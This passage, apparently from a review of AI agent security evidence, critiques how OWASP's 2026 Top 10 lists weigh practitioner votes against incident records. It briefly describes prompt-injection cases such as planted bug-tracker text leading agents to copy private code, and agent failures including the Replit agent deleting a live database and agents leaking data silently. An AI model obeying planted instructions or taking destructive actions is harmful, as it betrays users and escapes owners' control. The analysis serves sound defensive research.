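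Two studies may not be comparable even if both are reproducible. In one study in the review, agents linked in a chain were especially easy to manipulate through their messages. In another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private data. Both results can be right, because the first study counted changed answers to multiple-choice questions and the second counted leaked personal details. Rerunning the studies wouldn't show whether chains are safer overall.

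### What testers would have to archive

The same model can act differently on the same request if its memory or a tool's reply has changed. Baek and colleagues therefore want testers to save the state of the whole system. Their recommendations amount to this list:

- the model's version and settings;
- every instruction the model received, including those from the harness;
- the tools, their versions and the agent's permissions;
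- the agent's starting memory and a snapshot of its surroundings;
- the connections between agents, if there are several;
- the scripts that ran and scored the test;
- the full record of each run.

Incident reports need similar detail. Of the 51 replications that at first failed with current models, 11 needed a product detail missing from the original report. Wang and colleagues also found that reports seldom include the earlier conversation or the tool result that came just before the harmful action.

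Only the developer can preserve a closed model, while anyone can keep a copy of an open one. Once a model is no longer available, outsiders can rescore the records of its runs, as Shaw did, but they can't test how it would have responded to a different email or a repaired inbox. To allow that, the developer would have to keep retired versions available to outside testers for some time after publishing figures about them.

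## Incident records and the OWASP rankings

Security teams use incident records and published risk rankings to judge which failures matter most in real use, which rebuilt incidents can't show. The best-known rankings come from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit foundation. Many companies use its "Top 10" lists to decide what to fix first. In 2026 OWASP compared practitioners' opinions with a large collection of records, and the two differed sharply on prompt injection.

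### Two lists

OWASP has separate lists for language models and agents. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software with a large language model (LLM) as a component. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers systems in which the model uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and takes actions. Invicti, which sells security testing for web applications, reports in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that OWASP considers neither list complete without the other.

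The agentic list is the older of the two current editions. OWASP (2025) dates it to 9 December 2025 and credits more than 100 contributors, although the title says 2026. The current LLM list followed in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) gives 3 August on the download page. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that OWASP's main page for the LLM list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. Anyone who cites a rank should therefore give the edition, because eight of the ten risks changed places:

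| Risk | 2026 rank | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency (more tools, permissions or autonomy than the job needs) | 3 | 6 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 |
| Unbounded consumption (runaway use of computing power or money) | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 |
| Hidden context exposure (called system prompt leakage in 2025) | 8 | 7 |
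| Vector and embedding weaknesses (flaws in how a system stores and finds text for the model) | 9 | 8 |
| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 |

A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. Improper output handling fell furthest, but Invicti reports that OWASP widened the entry to include programs that automatically load links in a model's output, the weakness that led to the Superhuman leak.

### How OWASP combined opinion and records

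Earlier editions of OWASP's LLM list relied on practitioners' judgement. For the 2026 edition, hundreds of practitioners voted again, and OWASP also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The security company ReversingLabs reports that the project built programs to sort these records into categories and found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. It also reports that the vote counted for three quarters of the result and the records for one quarter.

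OWASP gave incident records the smaller weight so that one noisy year of data could not outweigh the collective judgement of practitioners. The project leaders said that a weight of one quarter is enough to move a risk "by a tier" when opinion and records are far apart. This is a reasonable way to use imperfect data, but the 2026 ranking is still based mainly on practitioners' opinions.

The practitioner vote and the incident records differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten based on the records alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the records. In the final list, prompt injection stayed first and misinformation rose two places to seventh.

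Accounts of where the two sources agreed are less consistent. Invicti calls sensitive information disclosure the one entry on which they "fully agree", then writes that they agree most clearly on excessive agency. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity also names excessive agency in a press release from OWASP (2026). These statements could all be true if one refers to exact rank and another to something broader, such as the size of the problem.

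### Why the averaging rule matters

Weights of 75% and 25% don't determine a ranking until OWASP also says what it averaged. The simplest choice would be the ranks themselves:

combined score = 0.75 × rank by vote + 0.25 × rank by records

The risk with the lowest score ranks first. If prompt injection came first by vote and twelfth by records, it would score 0.75 + 3 = 3.75. A risk that came third by both would score 3 and rank above it. Prompt injection would still rank below that risk if it came eleventh by records, just outside the top ten, because it would score 3.5.

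This makes it unlikely that the final list is a plain average of ranks. If Invicti's "fully agree" means that sensitive information disclosure had the same rank in the vote and the records, that rank can't have been first, because prompt injection won the vote. With a plain average, ranking second or third in both would have put it first overall, ahead of prompt injection. At fourth or lower, it could have finished second only if the risks that beat it in the vote did very badly in the records.

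OWASP might instead have averaged scores, which show how far apart the risks are. Suppose prompt injection gets 90 points out of 100 in the vote and 10 in the records, for a combined score of 70. If sensitive information disclosure gets 70 and 60, it scores 67.5 and comes second. With five more points in the vote, it would score 71.25 and come first. (All these scores are invented.)

The records' influence also depends on how the scores are scaled. If a risk's record score is its share of all records, the scores might range from 2% to 20%, and a weight of one quarter would reduce that 18-point difference to 4.5 points. Vote scores ranging from 20 to 90 would still differ by 52.5 points after a weight of three quarters. The records would then have far less influence than "a quarter" suggests.

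Misinformation's seventh place doesn't help identify the rule. A risk that came ninth by vote and second by records would have a weighted average rank of 7.25, which fits seventh place, but averaging scores instead of ranks could also put it seventh.

It is also unclear whether a formula alone kept prompt injection first. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders said that the balance between vote and records determines every final rank. Invicti, however, says prompt injection ranks first mainly because of OWASP's argument that good defences keep the number of records low. Either that argument explains a rank the formula had already produced, or somebody used it to overrule the formula. OWASP could remove the doubt by publishing the vote score, the record score and the calculation that combined them for every risk it considered.

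### What counts as an incident

OWASP describes its records as real-world incidents, but a vulnerability database mostly lists flaws, whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, is listed in such databases although it is a demonstration, not an incident.

The records are only a partly independent check on demonstrations, because a security company that finds a flaw, publishes the attack and obtains a CVE number can impress voters and add a database entry with the same piece of work. Harm databases are a better guide to actual damage, so OWASP should report their results separately from those of vulnerability databases. If misinformation entries come mostly from harm databases and supply chain entries from vulnerability databases, their counts are in different units and shouldn't be ranked together.

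The size of a collection also depends on what counts as an incident. ROGUE-AI, the project that rebuilt incidents as experiments, started from 253 incidents, about one thirtieth of OWASP's total. It looked for agent failures, whereas OWASP's collection covers language models generally.

Sorting the records introduces further errors. OWASP left out 1,075 of them, or 14%, because they lacked detail. This is harmless if the excluded records resemble the rest, but reports may lack detail more often for some risks than for others. For example, a company whose assistant leaks data has good reasons to publish as little as possible about how it happened.

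An invented example shows how much this can matter for a small category. Suppose 2% of the 6,639 sorted records, or 133, really concern prompt injection. A classifier that catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag about 171 records, 65 of them wrongly. If a tenth of the 1,075 discarded records also concerned prompt injection, the true number would be about 240. Going from 133 to 240 could easily move a category several places in the ranking if its neighbours had similar counts.

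ReversingLabs gives no error rate for the classifiers. Measuring one would require people to label a random sample by hand and compare their labels with the classifiers' output. That is practical at this scale. Academic researchers studying 295 GitHub security advisories labelled 100 of them by hand, using the categories of OWASP's 2025 list.

People would disagree about some labels too. When OWASP launched the agentic list, it named the Replit agent's deletion of a live database as an example of "rogue agents", which act on their own against their owners' wishes. But ROGUE-AI's reconstruction pointed to the agent's work sharing a database with the live site, so "excessive agency" would be an equally sensible label.

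### Failures that nobody reports

Most failures never reach a public record, and the share that does probably differs greatly between risks. Users can see a chatbot's false answer and complain about it or post a screenshot, but they may not notice a successful prompt injection. In Shaw's tests, for example, an agent leaked data without telling the user.

Suppose people report one in five harmful false answers but only one in 100 data thefts by prompt injection. If 1,000 of each occur, the records will contain 200 cases of misinformation and ten of prompt injection. A ranking based on those records would put misinformation far above prompt injection, even though the two were equally frequent. These rates are also invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

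Reporting laws could reduce this bias, but the newest European one may do little for agents. Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of digital products to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, describes this requirement as "aimed elsewhere". If an agent causes damage by deleting files with permissions its owner gave it, the maker may have no exploited flaw to report.

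Security companies can fill part of the gap with counts from their own products, which include attempts that did no harm. Barracuda's report of a phishing campaign with hidden instructions for AI assistants came from such monitoring. These counts show that attackers are trying something, but they are hard to interpret. If a company detects 50% more injections after gaining 50% more customers, the risk to each customer may not have changed. One campaign that sends the same email to 100,000 people could be counted as 100,000 detections or as one. Products also usually block the injections they detect, so nobody learns whether the agent would have followed the instructions.

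### Do good defences explain the missing injections?

OWASP's explanation for the low number of prompt injection records is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti reports that OWASP calls this a "defense effect".

The logic is sound, since a bank that is rarely robbed because it has a strong vault still needs the vault. But a low count alone doesn't show that defences are the reason. Fifty recorded attacks could be what remains of 5,000 attempts after defences stopped 99% of them, or of 100 attempts after they stopped half. The first case would justify OWASP's ranking much better than the second.

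OWASP takes the many recorded cases of misinformation as a sign that voters underrate it, and the few recorded cases of prompt injection as a sign that the records understate that risk. Each conclusion may be right, but together they mean that records can raise a risk's standing more easily than they can lower it. Security teams also work hard on other risks, such as the software supply chain, and a fair method would make the same allowance for those.

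There are at least three rival explanations, and each would leave different traces:

| Why there are few records | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop most attacks | Logs full of blocked harmful attempts, and more incidents at organisations with weak defences |
| Demonstrations have inflated the vote | Few serious attempts even against unprotected systems, and lower rankings from voters who have handled real cases |
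| The classifiers file injections under the damage they cause | Many injections among the records of leaked data and harmful actions |
| The databases don't accept many injections | Confirmed attacks in vendors' files that never received a public entry |

Some evidence bears on the first two. Khodayari and colleagues found that site operators had placed most injections on the web themselves, and Google found few advanced attacks there. These findings don't suggest that defences are holding back a large number of attacks. But both counts covered public web pages, and an attacker who wants a company's data is more likely to send an email or plant a document, which a web crawl would never find.

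Expert accounts of defences are also hard to reconcile with OWASP's explanation. Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. The adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* got past published defences too. If determined attackers were common, they should have caused many incidents against defences like these.

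OWASP can answer that the defences around the model are the ones that matter. Its main advice is to assume that attackers will fool the model and to limit what it can then reach. If an agent obeys a malicious email but can't send anything out, the injection succeeds without causing an incident. This could explain why there are few incidents even though models are vulnerable. If so, injections should cause more harm where agents have broad permissions. To test this, OWASP would need to compare the permissions of agents that were involved in incidents with those of agents that weren't, but incident databases only cover the former.

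The two explanations about record-keeping have better direct support. Eric describes a diagram in OWASP's document that separates how an attack gets in from the factors that make it worse and the damage it causes. One attack can therefore belong to several of the ten categories. If a hostile email makes an assistant leak a customer list, the way in is prompt injection and the damage is sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that gives each record one label can apply only one of these categories, and a short report of the leak will usually describe the damage more clearly than the cause.

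Some injections never get a public entry. Anthropic, for example, didn't treat Rehberger's attack on Auto Mode as a flaw, and a vendor that takes this view has no reason to request a CVE number. One case can't show how many records are missing for this reason.

These explanations can all be partly right. The best available test would be to take a random sample of the records about leaked data and harmful actions, find the fullest account of each incident, and count how many began with hostile text. If a third did, how incidents are filed would explain much of the gap between the vote and the records. If almost none did, OWASP would need evidence of blocked attacks to defend its explanation.

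### Who makes the lists

Vendors' research could influence the lists through the people who write them, the examples they cite and voters' impressions. Only some of this influence is documented.

OWASP names many of the vend/or staff involved in its rankings. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement of the agentic list by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, names 11 members of the expert review board. Six work for companies that sell agents, cloud services or security products: two at Microsoft and one each at Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Oracle and Zenity. Three others come from the US standards agency NIST and Britain's Alan Turing Institute.

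The LLM list has similar ties. Wilson is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and Palo Alto Networks says it contributed to the list. In September 2026 OWASP announced four new sponsors of the wider project: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo. The announcement included supportive statements from several security companies, among them PromptArmor, which runs FrontierBreach.

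None of this shows that anyone distorted a ranking. These companies have much of the relevant experience, and a review board without their staff would know less about attacks on real products. The reviewers' employers also have different interests, since Microsoft wants customers to trust its agents while Zenity sells protection for agents. But a practitioner who sells or builds defences against prompt injection all day may sincerely overestimate how common it is. OWASP could check for this by splitting the vote by type of employer and publishing each group's ranking. If people at banks and hospitals also put prompt injection first, there would be little reason left to worry about vendor bias.

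### The examples behind the agentic list

The influence of vendors' demonstrations on the text of the lists is also documented. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a case for six of the ten agentic risks:

| Risk in the agentic list | Case named at launch | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | EchoLeak | Demonstration |
| Tool misuse | Amazon Q | Attack on a released product |
| Identity and privilege abuse | None | |
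| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | GitHub MCP exploit | Demonstration |
| Unexpected code execution | AutoGPT | Demonstration |
| Memory and context poisoning | Gemini memory attack | Demonstration |
| Insecure communication between agents | None | |
| Cascading failures | None | |
| Exploitation of human trust in agents | None | |
| Rogue agents | Replit | Incident |

Only two of the six happened outside research. Someone slipped destructive instructions into Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, and Amazon released the altered version. Replit's agent deleted a customer's live data. The other four are researchers' attacks, at least two of them from security companies. Aim Security found EchoLeak, and Invariant Labs published the attack on GitHub's MCP tools.

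The announcement nevertheless says of all ten, "These are not theoretical risks," and calls them the lived experience of early adopters. It gives readers nothing to check for the four without a case. It describes cascading failures, for example, only as false signals that spread through automated pipelines with growing effects. Demonstrations are a good reason to list a risk as something to prepare for, but they don't show that it has already hurt anyone.

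OWASP also cites Invariant Labs in its newer LLM list, for an example in the prompt injection entry. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, reproduces part of that entry. In the example, an attacker plants text in a place such as a bug tracker, and the user's agent reads it and then copies private code with the user's own permissions.

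A citation shows that OWASP used a demonstration to explain a risk, not that the demonstration changed the risk's rank. Prompt injection already ranked first in the original 2023 list, when the risks were still theoretical, according to Wilson. Vendors' figures on today's agents can't have put it there, but they may have helped keep it there. The earlier lists may have helped too, because everyone who voted in 2026 could see the previous rankings.

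Success rates plausibly influence voters, but this is unconfirmed. No published account of the vote describes what evidence practitioners had in mind. OWASP would have to ask them, and could do so with a short ballot question on whether they have seen the failure in a real system, in a test, or only in other people's reports.

### From the category back to the figure

The OWASP rankings also influence vendors, who can design tests and group products around the categories. For example, Forcepoint researchers noted that OWASP's 2025 examples of prompt injection included a hidden instruction aimed at an AI summariser. They then built a test of an email summariser to demonstrate the attack.

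Wilson, who leads the list, told ReversingLabs that the result was "a good educational demonstration", simple and reproducible, and that the problem had been known almost from the start. The praise is fair, because demonstrating a known problem helps people understand it. But a reader who sees OWASP's example, Forcepoint's test and Wilson's endorsement has seen one idea three times. If voters remember the test when they next rank the risks, the list will have helped produce evidence for its own first place, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

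Vendors also sell products under the OWASP categories. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026), published on the website of the internet company Akamai, explains the new list and presents Akamai's Firewall for AI alongside the risks. OWASP helps buyers find such products through a directory of AI security solutions, which it expanded in September 2026. The directory also gives vendors a commercial reason to want their subject on the Top 10 and to keep it there.

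The widely repeated 87% figure for cascading failures has no documented connection to OWASP's decision to list that risk. OWASP published the agentic list 12 days before the Galileo post that most resembles the figure's supposed source, so that post can't have shaped the list. OWASP contributors could have read Galileo's earlier posts on cascading errors, but those posts don't contain the figure.

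The reverse connection, that the OWASP list encouraged writers to cite the figure, is more plausible. OWASP's announcement gave no case or number for cascading failures, so a precise statistic would have been convenient for a writer explaining the new category. The dates allow this, but they don't show that anyone chose the figure for that reason. An earlier draft of the list was also public, so the category may have been familiar before December.

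### How a ranking reaches policy

OWASP's categories circulate more widely than its explanations of how it ranked them. According to Invicti, an appendix to the 2026 LLM list maps the ten risks to nine other frameworks, including two from NIST. Companies use such mappings to show auditors that they have covered each risk. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and NVIDIA refer to OWASP's earlier guidance on agents in their own security documents, and that national cybersecurity agencies helped review the agentic list.

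A compliance table that maps risks to controls doesn't show whether a real incident, a vendor's demonstration or a vote supports each risk. Cascading failures and rogue agents therefore look equally well established in it, although OWASP's announcement named a real case for only one of them. Anyone who writes rules from such a table should check what evidence the OWASP entry for each risk cites. OWASP could make this easier by marking each risk with the strongest evidence behind it.
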